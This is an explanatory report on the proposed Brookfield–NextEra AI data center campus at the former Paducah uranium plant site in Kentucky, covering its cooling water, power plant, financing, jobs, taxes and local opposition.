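A new power plant would usually use cooling towers, but at 85% of full output they would consume about 8 million gallons of water a day, more than the promised limit of 5 million. Staying within that limit would hold the plant's average output to about 0.8 GW if the limit applied to withdrawals, or 1 GW if it applied to consumption. Either is far less than the 1.8 GW the campus could draw.

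Passing river water through the plant once might barely meet the limit if the partners were counting only the water consumed. But it would require a huge new intake, and federal rules to protect fish make this method very hard to use at a new power plant.

That leaves an air-cooled condenser, or a hybrid that uses towers only in hot weather. Both are proven, but an air-cooled condenser costs more to build and works less well in hot weather, when the campus would need the most power for cooling. The steam turbines would supply about 680 MW of the plant's 2 GW. If they lost 10% of their output on a hot afternoon, the plant would lose 68 MW, about a third of its 0.2 GW margin over the campus's maximum load.

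NextEra could also be planning simple turbines, which need very little cooling water but burn much more gas. Or the partners may have published the 5 million figure before anyone designed the gas plant. According to the question sheet, NextEra is still analyzing where the plant's water should come from, which supports that explanation. The figure is better treated as a goal until NextEra names a cooling method.

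### The river water plant

The project may reuse the site's own water plant, which treats water from the Ohio River. The plant's nominal capacity is six times what the project needs. But if both the campus and the gas plant used evaporative cooling, they would need about 29 million gallons a day, almost all of that capacity.

Parts of the water equipment date to about 1942, when they served the wartime munitions works, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's December 2021 *Site Evaluation Report for the C-611 Water Treatment Plant Ancillary Facilities*. TVA operates the river pumping station at its Shawnee coal plant, and 36-inch pipes carry the water to the site. The treatment plant softens the water with lime, adds chemicals that make dirt clump together, and lets the clumps settle in basins. It also filters and chlorinates the water used for drinking.

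The plant was still operating in 2021. That April, inspectors found standing water in the pump house basement, and a diesel generator there no longer worked. The department wrote the report partly to plan for the buildings' eventual demolition. The department has since installed a smaller pump to match the site's reduced needs.

Reusing the river plant is still reasonable. Its intake and pipes are probably worth more than the old buildings, because replacing them would mean digging a new route and working in the river. Brookfield and NextEra would need TVA's cooperation, larger pumps, and an inspection of the pipes, and they would have to leave enough water for the cleanup. The data center might not need the river plant once its closed cooling loop was full, so the case for restoring the plant depends mostly on the gas plant.

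The department originally promoted the site's water. The law firm Perkins Coie, summarizing the Request for Offers, wrote that abundant water made the site practical for data centers with water cooling systems. A closed cooling system makes that advantage much less important.

### Getting permission to take the water

Kentucky's administrative regulation *Water withdrawal permits, criteria, reports* generally requires a state permit for withdrawals averaging more than 10,000 gallons a day. The project's limit is 500 times that amount. The rule covers groundwater as well as rivers and lakes, so it would also apply to a well.

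Applicants must state a maximum daily withdrawal for each month. The Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet, the state's environmental agency, also asks about water storage and any plan for droughts. These answers would be more useful than the current promise, because cooling needs peak in summer and a yearly average can hide very high water use in July.

The gas plant might be exempt from needing a state water withdrawal permit, depending on who owns it. The copy of the state law at FindLaw exempts water used in steam power plants owned by companies whose retail rates the PSC regulates. An older copy at Justia also exempts plants that need a certificate of environmental compatibility from the PSC. NextEra seems to meet neither condition, so it would most likely need a permit. If Big Rivers owned the plant, the exemption would probably apply.

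The old uranium plant had a permit to withdraw water from the Ohio River. If the project used the same intake, the state would have to decide whether to amend an existing permit or require a new one. The public would learn more about the plan from a new application. No application for the project has become public.

Governor Andy Beshear's August order may lead to closer scrutiny. A state environmental official said the cabinet wouldn't issue a permit that failed to protect natural resources, States Newsroom reported. TeraWulf says its Kentucky projects will meet the order's requirements, according to WEKU's *Developer says KY data center with Anthropic ties meets new limits* (2026). A March bill in the Kentucky General Assembly (2026) proposed a stricter test. Before starting operations, owners of data centers with a peak demand of 15 MW or more would have to study whether the water supply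 was adequate and how their use would affect nearby wells and streams.

### Objections about the Ohio River

Protect McCracken County formed in response to the area's two uranium enrichment projects, as WKMS's *New McCracken County group calling for transparency on local nuclear developments* (2026) describes, and later raised questions about the data center. The group objects that the work would be done beside a river that supplies drinking water to 5 million people downstream, according to the Associated Press report in the West Kentucky Star.

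That number is probably wrong for this location. About 5 million people drink from the entire Ohio River, and most of them live upstream of Paducah, which is less than 50 miles from where the river joins the Mississippi. Cities farther down the Mississippi, including New Orleans, also draw drinking water from it, but by then the Ohio's water has mixed with a lot of other water.

The project is also very unlikely to cause a shortage. Greater Paducah Economic Development puts the river's flow past the site at 130 billion to 190 billion gallons a day. Five million gallons is less than 0.004% of that. Even if the flow were 10 billion gallons a day, the low end of the range in the partners' question sheet, the share would be 0.05%. A gas plant with cooling towers would roughly double or triple these percentages, which would still be tiny. The partners point to the Olmsted Dam, finished in 2018,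 which keeps the river higher in dry periods. The higher level helps keep an intake under water but doesn't add water to the river.

Water quality is a better reason for concern. A gas plant with cooling towers would discharge about 2 million gallons a day of water containing concentrated salts and treatment chemicals. The old uranium plant had to treat its cooling water before releasing it because it contained corrosion inhibitors and other contaminants. Builders would also have to control muddy runoff from hundreds of acres, some of which may be contaminated. An air-cooled gas plant would avoid most of the wastewater, so NextEra's choice of cooling method will affect the river more than any of Brookfield's promises about the data center.

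## Where the $100 billion would come from

The $100 billion would come from several investors. Brookfield would probably need about $20 billion for the data center and NextEra about $10 billion for the power equipment, and somebody would have to spend another $70 billion on servers and chips. Brookfield is trying to raise only $10 billion for its AI fund, so it would have to borrow heavily and bring in other investors. Lenders will want a signed tenant first, and the partners haven't announced one.

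### What the money would buy

A Brookfield spokesperson told the Associated Press that 30% of the $100 billion would go toward building the data center and the power components, the West Kentucky Star reported. The rest would pay for equipment such as servers, routers and chips. This is the only breakdown the partners have given, and in it the $100 billion is the cost of Paducah alone. In the same report, Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "tens of billions of dollars of investment" in western Kentucky. His figure is closer to the construction share and may better indicate how much would be spent in the region, since the chips would be made elsewhere.

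The table divides the 30% further. It uses the prices of similar gas plants and assumes four-hour batteries at $200 to $300 per kilowatt-hour.

| Part of the project | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Servers, routers and chips | $70 billion |
| Data center buildings, with their cooling and electrical equipment | about $20 billion |
| Gas plant | $6.3 billion to $7.5 billion |
| Batteries | $2.1 billion to $3.1 billion |

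The $20 billion is what remains, and it would have to cover any new power lines. That is about $17 million per megawatt of compute capacity. Recent AI data centers have typically cost $10 million to $15 million per megawatt before chips, so the estimate leaves some room for lines and overruns.

Chips account for a slightly larger share of spending at Paducah than Brookfield expects across the industry. Brookfield's *Building the Backbone of AI* (2025) divides a $7 trillion build-out into $4 trillion for computing, $2 trillion for data centers, $0.5 trillion for power and $0.5 trillion for related businesses. Computing is about 62% of the total if the related businesses are excluded, compared with 70% at Paducah.

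### The cost per gigawatt

The whole project would cost about $56 billion per gigawatt of utility capacity, or $83 billion per gigawatt of compute capacity. The first figure is better for comparisons because developers usually quote the power of a whole site.

Few developers publish both the cost and the capacity of a project. Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, could cost $500 billion, according to Bickel and Carr Smyth of the Associated Press. OpenAI has described it as a 10 GW program, which works out to $50 billion per gigawatt. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's own products. At Huang's estimate, 1.8 GW would cost $90 billion to $108 billion.

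The estimated cost of the buildings alone also looks normal. In Meta's 2025 financing for its Louisiana site, the buildings and their long-lived equipment came to $27 billion for a little over 2 GW, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt. The Paducah estimate is $20 billion for 1.8 GW, or about $11 billion per gigawatt.

The project website describes the $100 billion as an estimate over 20 years. Data center owners usually write off AI chips over five or six years, so the campus would need about four sets in that time. If $70 billion had to buy all four, each set would cost $17.5 billion, or less than $15 billion per gigawatt of compute capacity, which is far below today's prices. The $100 billion more likely covers filling the campus once, perhaps with some early replacements, and running it for 20 years would cost a lot more.

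Brookfield has also given conflicting capacity figures. Sikander Rashid, who heads its AI infrastructure business, told investors a week after the announcement that Paducah would support more than 2 GW of compute capacity, according to Brookfield Asset Management's *Q2 2026 Conference Call & Webcast Transcript* (2026). The site would draw at most 1.8 GW, so it couldn't run 2 GW of computers. He probably confused computing with generation, and the joint release's "over 1.2 GW" is the figure to use.

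### How a lease would pay for the buildings

Developers usually pay for a data center through project finance, which means borrowing against that project's future income rather than against the developer's whole business. Brookfield would set up a company that owned only the campus. Investors would put in equity, making them owners of the project and the first to lose money if it failed.

The company would then negotiate a long lease with a tenant and use it to seek a construction loan from banks. The banks would also look for permits, a power contract and a builder committed to a price. They would release the loan in stages as the work advanced, usually after the investors had spent some or all of their own money. The project would earn nothing during construction, so the company would add the interest to the loan or pay it from the budget.

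Once the tenant moved in and started paying rent, the riskiest period would be over. The company could replace the construction loan with cheaper, longer-term debt, often from insurers and pension funds. Brookfield could also sell part of its stake and use the money elsewhere.

The size of the loan depends mostly on the rent and the length of the lease. Suppose the buildings cost $20 billion and the rent leaves $2.2 billion a year after running costs. Assume lenders require $1.30 of income for every dollar of debt payments, as a cushion. The company can then make debt payments of up to $2.2 billion ÷ 1.3, or about $1.69 billion a year. At 6.5% interest over 15 years, each dollar of annual payment repays a loan of $9.40, so the lease supports a loan of $15.9 billion. Investors have to provide the other $4.1 billion.

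| Length of lease and loan | Interest rate | Loan | Equity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 6.5% | $15.9 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 15 years | 8.5% | $14.1 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 10 years | 6.5% | $12.2 billion | $7.8 billion |
| 5 years | 6.5% | $7.0 billion | $13.0 billion |

A rate of 6.5% is a reasonable guess, because Brookfield Asset Management's ten-year notes paid 5.298% in the second quarter of 2026 and a single unfinished project would have to pay more.

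The ten-year row matters because the land lease's first term is limited to ten years. If lenders wanted their money back within that term, the equity needed would nearly double, so a firm right to renew could be worth several billion dollars to Brookfield.

With a 15-year lease, investors in this example would keep about $0.5 billion a year after debt payments, a return of about 9% a year even if the buildings were worth nothing when the lease ended. Brookfield tells investors that it judges projects this way, counting only the income from the first contract. But it has also told them that its main infrastructure funds have consistently earned returns in the mid-teens. To earn that much at Paducah, it would have to charge a higher rent, build for less, or count on the buildings keeping some of their value.

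If the buildings were finished but had no power, each month of delay would cost about $86 million in interest at 6.5% and $183 million in lost rent.

### Who would buy the chips

The partners haven't said who would buy the $70 billion of equipment. The Paducah American Energy Hub fact sheet lists Brookfield as responsible for financing "the data center", which could mean only the buildings.

The simplest arrangement for Brookfield would be to lease to a tenant that brought its own chips. A large cloud company could pay for them from its profits or by selling ordinary corporate bonds, which investors would judge on the company's whole business. Brookfield would then be a landlord with a $20 billion project, and most of the $100 billion would not go through it.

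Brookfield could also buy the chips and sell computing power. It launched a company called Radiant in February 2026 to build and operate AI data centers, according to BriefGlance's *Brookfield Launches Radiant to Build Global AI Factories with $100B Fund* (2026). Rashid told investors that shortages of chips and power left Brookfield well placed to sign "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays whether or not it uses the service. Lenders could accept such a contract and the chips as security.

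Owning the chips would be much riskier than owning the buildings, because chips lose value so fast that the loan has to be short. If Brookfield borrowed 80% of the $70 billion at 8% and repaid it over five years, the payments would be about $14 billion a year, more than eight times the annual payments on the buildings. If a customer left in the third year, Brookfield would have aging chips and still owe about $25 billion.

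A leasing company could take on that risk instead. Investors set up a company that borrows money, buys chips and rents them to the user. Fintool's *Apollo Deploys $7 Billion to Finance Nvidia GPUs for Musk's xAI* (2026) describes two such deals. In each, the investment firm Apollo lent about $3.5 billion to a company buying Nvidia chips for xAI. Paducah would need about ten times as much as the two deals combined.

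Nvidia is trying to greatly expand this kind of financing. On August 10, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced plans with Brookfield and five other financial firms for independent platforms that would raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. Gillespie (2026) reported that the deals would use computing equipment as collateral for new debt. Paducah's chips would take up about 14% of that total. But the firms have signed only memorandums of understanding, according to w.media's *NVIDIA and six finance firms to mobilize over US$ 500 billion* (2026). None of the announcements ties the money to Paducah.

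The choice will probably depend on the tenant. A cloud company with large profits can borrow more cheaply than a leasing company, while a younger AI company may prefer to rent. Either way, recovering $70 billion over five years at 8% would take $17.5 billion a year. Rent and electricity would bring the total to more than $20 billion a year, which very few companies could credibly promise to pay.

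### Brookfield's fund and its program

Several different sums of about $100 billion appear in accounts of Brookfield's AI business, so it is easy to mistake one for another.

| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | The equity Brookfield wants to raise for its AI infrastructure fund |
| About $100 billion | Everything the wider program could buy, including with partners' money and debt |
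| Up to $100 billion | Private investment that Brookfield expects Paducah to attract |
| About $100 billion | Assets Brookfield already manages across the AI industry, according to the business publication The Logic |

Brookfield launched the program in late 2025. Weil, the law firm that advised it, announced an initial closing, in which the first investors formally committed $5 billion. They included Brookfield, Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund. The fund's target is $10 billion, and the other $90 billion would come from debt and from co-investors, who put money directly into particular projects. Brookfield hasn't published the split. If debt covered 80% of the $100 billion, co-investors would have to provide about $10 billion, as much as the fund.

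The amount the fund has raised since then is unclear. Rashid told investors in August 2026 that Brookfield had held a "first close" at the end of June, but did not give an amount. Weil's closing may have been for founding partners and this one for a wider group. Brookfield raised $12.5 billion for infrastructure and energy in the second quarter and attributed $11.1 billion of that to other strategies. If the $12.5 billion includes the AI fund, the fund raised at most $1.4 billion in the quarter.

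The best later evidence is secwatch.observer's *Brookfield Asset Management Q3 FRE $864M (+15%), DE $763M (+15%)* (2026), an automated summary of Brookfield's November filing. It lists a combined $10 billion raised for AI infrastructure and infrastructure debt over the past year. If that includes the original $5 billion, the AI fund had probably raised between $5 billion and $10 billion and was still short of its target. Brookfield Asset Management's *Press Releases* (2026) has no announcement from August 10 to November 6 of a final closing, a Paducah tenant or a signed lease.

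The fund couldn't sensibly pay for Paducah alone. ION Analytics has pointed out that one reason to create a dedicated AI fund is to keep an investment firm's other funds from holding too much of one thing, and the same caution applies within the AI fund. A fifth of its $10 billion would cover about half the equity in the 15-year example. The rest would have to come from co-investors or Brookfield's other funds. Connor Teskey, Brookfield's asset management chief, told investors that the firm's AI deals "are not all going in the AI fund" and that its real estate, credit, infrastructure and energy funds would take part.

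Bruce Flatt's remark that Paducah would be "the seed" of a $100 billion plan is therefore hard to take literally. When he made it, the program was about eight months old and already had other large deals. Brookfield had expanded one of them, a partnership to finance Bloom Energy's on-site power equipment, from $5 billion to $25 billion. If Paducah used the full $100 billion, no money would be left for other projects.

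Rashid's version a week later makes more sense. He described the program and the project separately and said Paducah was expected to "attract" up to $100 billion, which could include NextEra's money and a tenant's spending on chips. Flatt was probably presenting Paducah as the showpiece of the program. If so, Brookfield's own investment there could be a small fraction of either the program's $100 billion or the project's.

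### NextEra's share

NextEra would spend roughly $8 billion to $11 billion on the gas plant and batteries, plus whatever it puts into transmission. According to Utility Dive, its chief executive, John Ketchum, has told investors that the company can also build power lines and gas pipelines for data centers, so NextEra's share could grow.

NextEra can afford a project of this size. Stanciuc puts the company's takeover of the utility Dominion at roughly $67 billion and reports that NextEra has told investors it expects to add up to 30 GW of generation for data centers by 2035. But Paducah would have to compete with those other projects for money. If all 30 GW were gas plants at recent prices, they would cost about $100 billion. In October 2026 the trade press reported that NextEra had secured $5.7 billion for its federal hubs, but it isn't clear whether any of that is for Paducah.

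Some public money may also be involved. The U.S. Department of Energy calls the project "privately funded", but federal law offers a tax credit, normally 30% of the cost, for new batteries that meet rules on wages and foreign parts. On the estimate above, the credit would be worth $0.6 billion to $0.9 billion.

Selling power on the regional market probably wouldn't cover the cost of the gas plant. Paying for a $7 billion plant over 20 years would take about $713 million a year, or $48 per megawatt-hour if the plant runs at 85% of capacity. Fuel would add about $26, bringing the total to roughly $74 before maintenance and staff. TeraWulf expects to pay only about $55 per megawatt-hour for power in Hancock County.

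Somebody therefore has to pay extra for the new plant, and the partners have promised that other customers won't. The extra cost is about $280 million a year at full output. That would be a serious loss for NextEra or Big Rivers, but it is less than 2% of what a tenant would spend each year on chips, rent and power, so Brookfield could add it to the rent without much effect on the tenant's decision to come.

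The lengths of the contracts are harder to reconcile. The chips might last five years, the building lease 15 and the power contract 20 or more. If the first tenant moved in during 2028 on a 15-year lease, it could leave in 2043. The gas plant isn't due until 2032, so a 20-year power contract would still have nine years left. NextEra will want a guarantor with a strong credit rating for those years. Big Rivers is the likely buyer, but it is far too small to provide that guarantee safely on its own.

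NextEra has so far given investors only general warnings. Its joint release with its partners ends with a long list of risks, including failure to go ahead with projects and defaults on project-specific loans. The company attaches much the same list to its other announcements, so investors can learn little from it about Paducah.

### Reasons to expect the money to appear

Brookfield Asset Management (2026) reported that it had raised $123 billion in the first nine months of the year. Its parent, Brookfield Corporation, had $207 billion available to invest, according to an automated summary of its third-quarter results. The $4.1 billion of equity in the example is about 2% of that $207 billion, although much of the money belongs to funds with other purposes.

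The first phase would also need much less than $100 billion. If it drew 500 MW, its buildings would cost about $5.6 billion and its chips about $19 billion. With the same 15-year lease terms, the equity for the buildings would be just over $1 billion. Brookfield could raise that easily and see how the first phase did before borrowing for the next.

In August, Brookfield's Teskey answered "Absolutely" when asked whether credit markets could support everything the AI industry had proposed. He said Brookfield was setting financing records at attractive rates. He has an interest in saying so, since Brookfield earns fees on these deals.

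His comments on risk are more useful because investors can hold him to them. He told them, "We don't build on spec," meaning that Brookfield starts work only after securing long-term income. This suggests that major construction at Paducah won't begin until a tenant has signed. That policy makes a half-finished or empty campus less likely, but it also means the announcement committed Brookfield to very little.

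### Reasons for doubt

Teskey was describing the credit markets of August 2026, but the project would have to keep borrowing for years after that. If nervous lenders raised the interest rate from 6.5% to 8.5%, the buildings would need $1.8 billion more in equity, which is manageable. If lenders stopped accepting chips as collateral, the damage would be far greater, because the chips make up 70% of the cost and few tenants could pay for them in cash.

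Paducah's financing could also become circular. Nvidia invests in Brookfield's AI fund, is a partner in Brookfield's computing business and is the most likely supplier of the campus's chips. Nvidia's money in the fund could help build a campus whose owner or tenant then buys Nvidia's products. Such deals can be sound if the final customer earns enough from AI to pay. If the customer doesn't, the deals make demand look stronger than it is, and the fund, the lenders and the chip supplier all lose money at once.

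Some of the losses could reach ordinary savers. *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* (Roytburg, 2026) suggested that the money for Nvidia's new platforms would come from people's retirement savings. Brookfield plans to supply real assets to a retirement product with the fund manager AllianceBernstein from 2027, and it also manages money for insurers. Neither arrangement has a known link to Paducah.

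Rashid conceded on the August call that it was reasonable to ask whether the industry was overbuilding, and that some investors would inevitably invest in the wrong places. Brookfield tries to protect itself by choosing its projects and customers carefully. If AI companies cut spending before one of them signs for Paducah, that approach would mean postponing the campus or building only a small part of it. NextEra would then have to decide whether to order turbines for a customer that might never need 2 GW.

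## Jobs, taxes and local opposition

McCracken County would gain much more from the project in taxes than in jobs. The campus and its power equipment would employ about 600 people, roughly half as many as worked at the uranium plant when enrichment ended. But $20 billion of new buildings would nearly quadruple the value of the county's taxable property, now about $7 billion. The partners haven't published a tax estimate, and the county could lose much of the revenue in legal disputes over exemptions. Most local officials support the project. Residents who want an independent study have little power to force one, because the federal government owns the land.

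### Where the job figures come from

The partners haven't explained how they arrived at their figures of 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. Both figures in the Paducah American Energy Hub's fact sheet cover the data center and the energy facilities together. The fact sheet doesn't divide the permanent jobs among Brookfield, NextEra, contractors and a future tenant.

The partners' figure of 600 jobs looks realistic on a rough check. Commonwealth Economics' *Potential Kentucky Data Center Sites by Region* (2026), written for the technology trade group NetChoice, models a 400 MW AI data center with about 200 permanent employees earning an average of $105,000. Half look after the computers, power and cooling, and the rest work in security, major repairs and grounds maintenance. At the same ratio, a 1.8 GW campus would need 900 people. But larger sites usually need fewer people per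 megawatt, and Meta promised about 500 jobs at its Louisiana site of more than 2 GW. A gas plant of this size would add fewer than 100 jobs.

The construction figure is also believable, at least as a peak. In the same model, there are 2,800 to 3,400 construction-related jobs in each of two years. Scaled up to 1.8 GW and spread over five years, that averages 5,000 to 6,100 jobs, not counting the gas plant and batteries. McCracken County has only about 68,000 people, and the two enrichment projects would need many of the same trades, so many of the builders would have to come from elsewhere. That would help hotels and restaurants but could push up rents.

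About 1,100 people worked at the uranium plant when it stopped enriching in 2013. The campus would replace just over half of those jobs, at about $167 million each. General Matter's enrichment plant would cost about $11 million per permanent job.

Some of the 600 jobs would go to people who move to the area or already have work. In *Questions Grow About Who Will Pay the Cost for Big Data Centers*, a report for the progressive Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, Martin (2026) notes that typically only 10% to 30% of the jobs from subsidized projects go to residents who were out of work, which would be 60 to 180 people at Paducah. Martin also cites a Brookings study in which data centers created jobs in other industries when cloud and AI companies built them for their own use, but not when the owners rented space to remote tenants. Brookfield plans to host other companies' computing, so Paducah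 may be closer to the second group.

### What the county and schools could tax

The federal government pays no local property tax on its land, but under section 132.195 of Kentucky law, a business that rents tax-exempt property generally pays tax on its interest in the lease at ordinary rates. The buildings and computers would belong to Brookfield or its tenant, so they would normally be taxable too.

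That could change if the parcel is a federal enclave, where the United States has exclusive jurisdiction and a state generally can't tax private property without permission from Congress. The department hasn't published the parcel's legal status. Local officials evidently expect to collect the taxes, but they would be safer with a lease clause requiring Brookfield to pay the taxes or an equivalent amount.

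The easiest tax to estimate is the school districts' tax on electricity sales, which is usually 3%, according to Niemeyer (2026) in *Some KY schools and local governments eye a data center tax windfall*. The full campus would have an estimated electricity bill of about $870 million a year, which would bring the schools about $26 million annually. A 500 MW first phase would bring them about $7 million.

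Property tax is harder to estimate because it depends on how the state and county value the buildings and chips. Two published estimates for other projects give a range. TeraWulf expects its $14 billion, 482 MW data center in Hancock County to pay more than $22 million in local taxes in its first year of operation. Commonwealth Economics estimates that a model 400 MW data center costing $4 billion would generate $338 million in local taxes over 12 years in a typical western Kentucky county. That is about $34 million a year if nearly all of it comes during the ten years of operation. The table scales both estimates up to Paducah, assuming the data center and its equipment cost $90 billion.

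| Estimate | Scaled by power | Scaled by cost |
|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, Hancock County | $82 million a year | $141 million a year |
| Commonwealth Economics' model | $152 million a year | $760 million a year |

The $760 million estimate is almost certainly too high. It assumes $70 billion of chips would be taxed at the same rate as the whole of a much cheaper project, but chips lose taxable value quickly. Going by the other three results, tax revenue would be roughly $80 million to $150 million a year at full size, or about $1,200 to $2,200 for each county resident. The gas plant and batteries would add to this if NextEra built them in McCracken County.

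The schools wouldn't keep all of their share. Kentucky's school funding formula assumes that every district raises 30 cents per $100 of taxable property, and the state reduces its aid by that amount. An extra $20 billion of property would count as $60 million a year in local revenue. That is probably more than the county's school district now gets in basic state aid, so the district could lose nearly all of that aid.

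Judge-Executive Craig Clymer, the county's elected head, said in Greater Paducah Economic Development's announcement that revenue from "property and employment" would let the county cut taxes and improve services. Very little of that revenue would come from employment. If 600 people earned $105,000 each and the county taxed wages at 1%, it would collect $630,000 a year.

### Tax breaks that could shrink the gain

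In 2025 the Kentucky legislature exempted data center equipment across the state from sales tax for up to 50 years. At the state's 6% rate, the exemption would save the buyer $4.2 billion on the first $70 billion of equipment at Paducah, and it would apply again whenever the owner replaced the chips. The county and schools wouldn't lose this money, since Kentucky's sales tax goes to the state.

Martin reported that the state hadn't approved any project for the exemption by May 2026, and no application for Paducah is public. The exemption costs the state money only if the campus would have come without it. A state audit in Georgia, which Martin cites, found that 70% of the data center projects there would have come anyway. Brookfield probably counted on Kentucky's exemption, because it was already law when the department invited offers, and at least 40 states offer some kind of subsidy. But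 Governor Andy Beshear has said he would support rolling back such incentives.

Local tax revenue also depends on whether data centers count as manufacturers under Kentucky law. The state exempts manufacturing machinery from local property tax and excludes energy used in manufacturing from the school utility tax. Mark Sommer, a Louisville tax attorney, argues that data centers qualify because they process data into a product. On behalf of a company proposing a data center campus, he has asked the state attorney general for an opinion. If a court agreed with him, Paducah's chips could be exempt from local property tax, though the buildings would still be taxable, and the schools could lose the $26 million a year from the tax on electricity.

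Jason Bailey, who runs the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, told Niemeyer there was "a huge risk" that courts would take away most of the promised local benefits. He wants the legislature to close the loophole, and the head of the state's school superintendents' association also wants the law clarified. McCracken County would be unwise to budget for tax revenue from the chips until the legislature acts.

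The county could also give up property tax voluntarily. A Kentucky county can issue industrial revenue bonds, buy a developer's property with the money and lease it back, which takes the property off the tax rolls. Bailey thinks counties are unlikely to do this for data centers while the projects are so unpopular. McCracken County has already granted an incentive package to Global Laser Enrichment, and Clymer told WKMS that a nondisclosure agreement covered its details. No incentive deal for the campus is public.

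### Who supports the project

Congressman Andy Barr was the project's most active political backer. West Kentucky Star's *$100 billion in private investment coming to Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant site* quotes a statement in which he said he had "personally advocated" for it with Energy Secretary Chris Wright. At the announcement, he presented it mainly as part of a race with China in which the winner would set the rules for AI. Barr's district is around Lexington, more than 200 miles from Paducah, but he was running for the US Senate in 2026 (West Kentucky Star, *Livingston County election results*), and the $100 billion project gave him something to offer voters in western Kentucky.

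Clymer supports the project mostly for its tax revenue, though he also seems to like the technology. He answered a petition against the data center with one sentence: "I'm fully supportive of AI." Paducah's mayor, George Bray, called the investment a "generational opportunity".

The cooperatives have a direct financial interest in the campus fees. Paducah Power System has announced no such interest, but its chief executive, Cory Hicks, said in Brookfield's version of the joint release that the utility was proud to support a mission "of national significance" and hoped for a stronger regional economy.

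Attorney General Russell Coleman congratulated Paducah in a video and said the data center would have its own energy source and so wouldn't directly raise neighbors' utility costs, according to LEX 18. His support is awkward because his office would examine the contract behind that claim on behalf of consumers, as it did in the TeraWulf case. His endorsement doesn't mean the office will be lenient with Paducah.

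### The governor's doubts

Beshear, a Democrat, would normally have been on stage for an investment of this size. His office told the Lexington Herald-Leader that none of the companies or agencies had briefed him, according to WUKY's *Republicans are applauding a massive Kentucky data center project* (2026). The organizers said they had invited him to the ceremony, which they could have done without briefing him. The Washington Examiner's *Beshear says Trump did not brief him before Kentucky data center plan* (2026) reported that two weeks later Beshear again said the Trump administration hadn't briefed him on the plan's scope.

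Beshear's office raised questions about energy costs, environmental effects and fair taxation, but he hasn't opposed the campus outright. Before the announcement, he said that he started out "skeptical" of all data center proposals, and that developers would have to pay for all their own energy and any new power plants they needed. He also wanted them to disclose the size of their investment so that people could see how much tax schools, counties and the state would receive. The Paducah partners have published the size of their investment but not how much tax it would generate.

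Beshear said that welcoming a data center would be "a very local decision" when he signed his data center order on August 6, eight days after the announcement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Andy Beshear orders data centers to prove they won’t hurt Kentucky ratepayers* (2026). That doesn't describe Paducah well, because the Department of Energy offered the land and chose the developers. Dujuan Thomas, a Paducah city commissioner, told petitioners that the decision was federal and that he had never voted on it.

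### Protect McCracken County

Opposition to the data center began before the companies announced it. *Keep Data Centers out of Kentucky*, an online petition started in March 2026, drew a little over 300 signatures. It warned about water, pollution and electric bills, but some of its numbers were badly wrong. For example, it put the average power use of a large data center at 70,000 megawatts or more, about 40 times the planned maximum at Paducah.

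Many residents didn't know what was planned. At a meeting in Paducah in April, Mark Donham, a former chair of the Paducah Citizens Advisory Board, listed what he had heard was coming, including a power plant, a data center and an enrichment plant. He said the public information "has not been very good", according to WKMS's *PSC meeting on nuclear power draws critical crowd in Paducah* (2026).

Erica Moore started Protect McCracken County the next month, at first to stop the enrichment projects. Its petition called for a moratorium on both until an independent study of their combined effects was complete. The petition gained more than 250 signatures in its first days, toward a goal of 5,000. Nearly a dozen people spoke against the enrichment projects at a special meeting of the county planning commission, and Moore suggested that the two enrichment companies and any AI developer share the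 cost of the study. The commissioners didn't respond to the speakers.

By July the group wanted the study to include the data center. Moore told Niemeyer that the group wasn't against development in general and that its main concern was building on a Superfund site. She called the request "very reasonable", and it is, because the campus, the gas plant and two enrichment plants would share roads, workers, river water and contaminated ground. Separate reviews could miss problems that only appear when they operate together.

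Bray told Niemeyer that an independent study wasn't "really in the cards", citing federal control of the site and the difficulty of deciding who would pay and who would choose the firm. Paying should be easy, since even a $10 million study would cost 0.01% of the planned investment, and the county and the state could choose the firm together. Getting the Department of Energy to wait for the results would be harder, because neither government can require it to. Bray preferred to protect residents through local regulation and oversight. Their protection would therefore depend largely on what local rules can cover.

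### How far county rules reach

McCracken County can't use zoning to stop the department from leasing its own land, because federal law overrides local law. The county's power over a private tenant is less clear. In a 1987 case about a mine in a national forest, *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock*, the Supreme Court let a state require an environmental permit from a private company on federal land. But it assumed that the state couldn't use land-use planning to forbid mining there. By that reasoning, a county noise limit would have a better chance in court than a ban on data centers. The county would have even less power if the site were a federal enclave.

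Zoning may not help opponents even where it applies. Greater Paducah Economic Development says the department's land has been zoned for heavy industry since the uranium plant opened. If that includes the 785 acres, Brookfield might not need a zoning change, in which case residents would not get the public hearing that usually comes with one.

The county would have more say over a gas plant on private land. The state siting board considers whether a merchant power plant meets the local planning and zoning rules in force when the company applied, so McCracken County would need to adopt any new rules before NextEra files. No NextEra application was public by early December 2026. If Big Rivers owned the plant, state law would probably exempt it from local planning approval.

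### Noise, light and traffic

Noise is the effect neighbors are most likely to notice every day. The campus's cooling fans and the gas plant would run day and night, and some people live just across from the federal site. With no barrier in the way, sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a bank of fans that measured 65 decibels at 500 feet would measure about 59 at 1,000 feet and 53 at 2,000. Sound from fans spread over hundreds of acres would fade more slowly near the campus, and a low hum carries farther than a high-pitched whine.

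The partners have promised to model the data center's noise before construction, test it afterward and monitor it during operation. In the Paducah American Energy Hub's question sheet, they also commit to meeting "local noise ordinances". That commitment would be stronger if the county set a clear noise limit at the property line, with a lower limit at night, and if the partners published their measurements. They also plan to study the effects of lighting but haven't set limits for it.

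Traffic would be worst during construction. If all 8,000 workers were on site at once and averaged 1.2 people per car, about 6,700 cars would arrive every day, not counting trucks. The partners haven't published a traffic plan.

### Public meetings and county decisions

The July announcement was a ceremony, not a public hearing. Organizers took guests to the site by bus, and hundreds of site workers attended. The partners promised public meetings during development, but no notice or report of one about the campus had appeared by early December 2026. The city and county held two educational meetings in June, but those were about nuclear energy (Operle, 2026, *Seeking nuclear-ready community designation, Paducah, McCracken County host educational meetings*). Bruce Wilcox of the local development agency has briefed county officials on the project.

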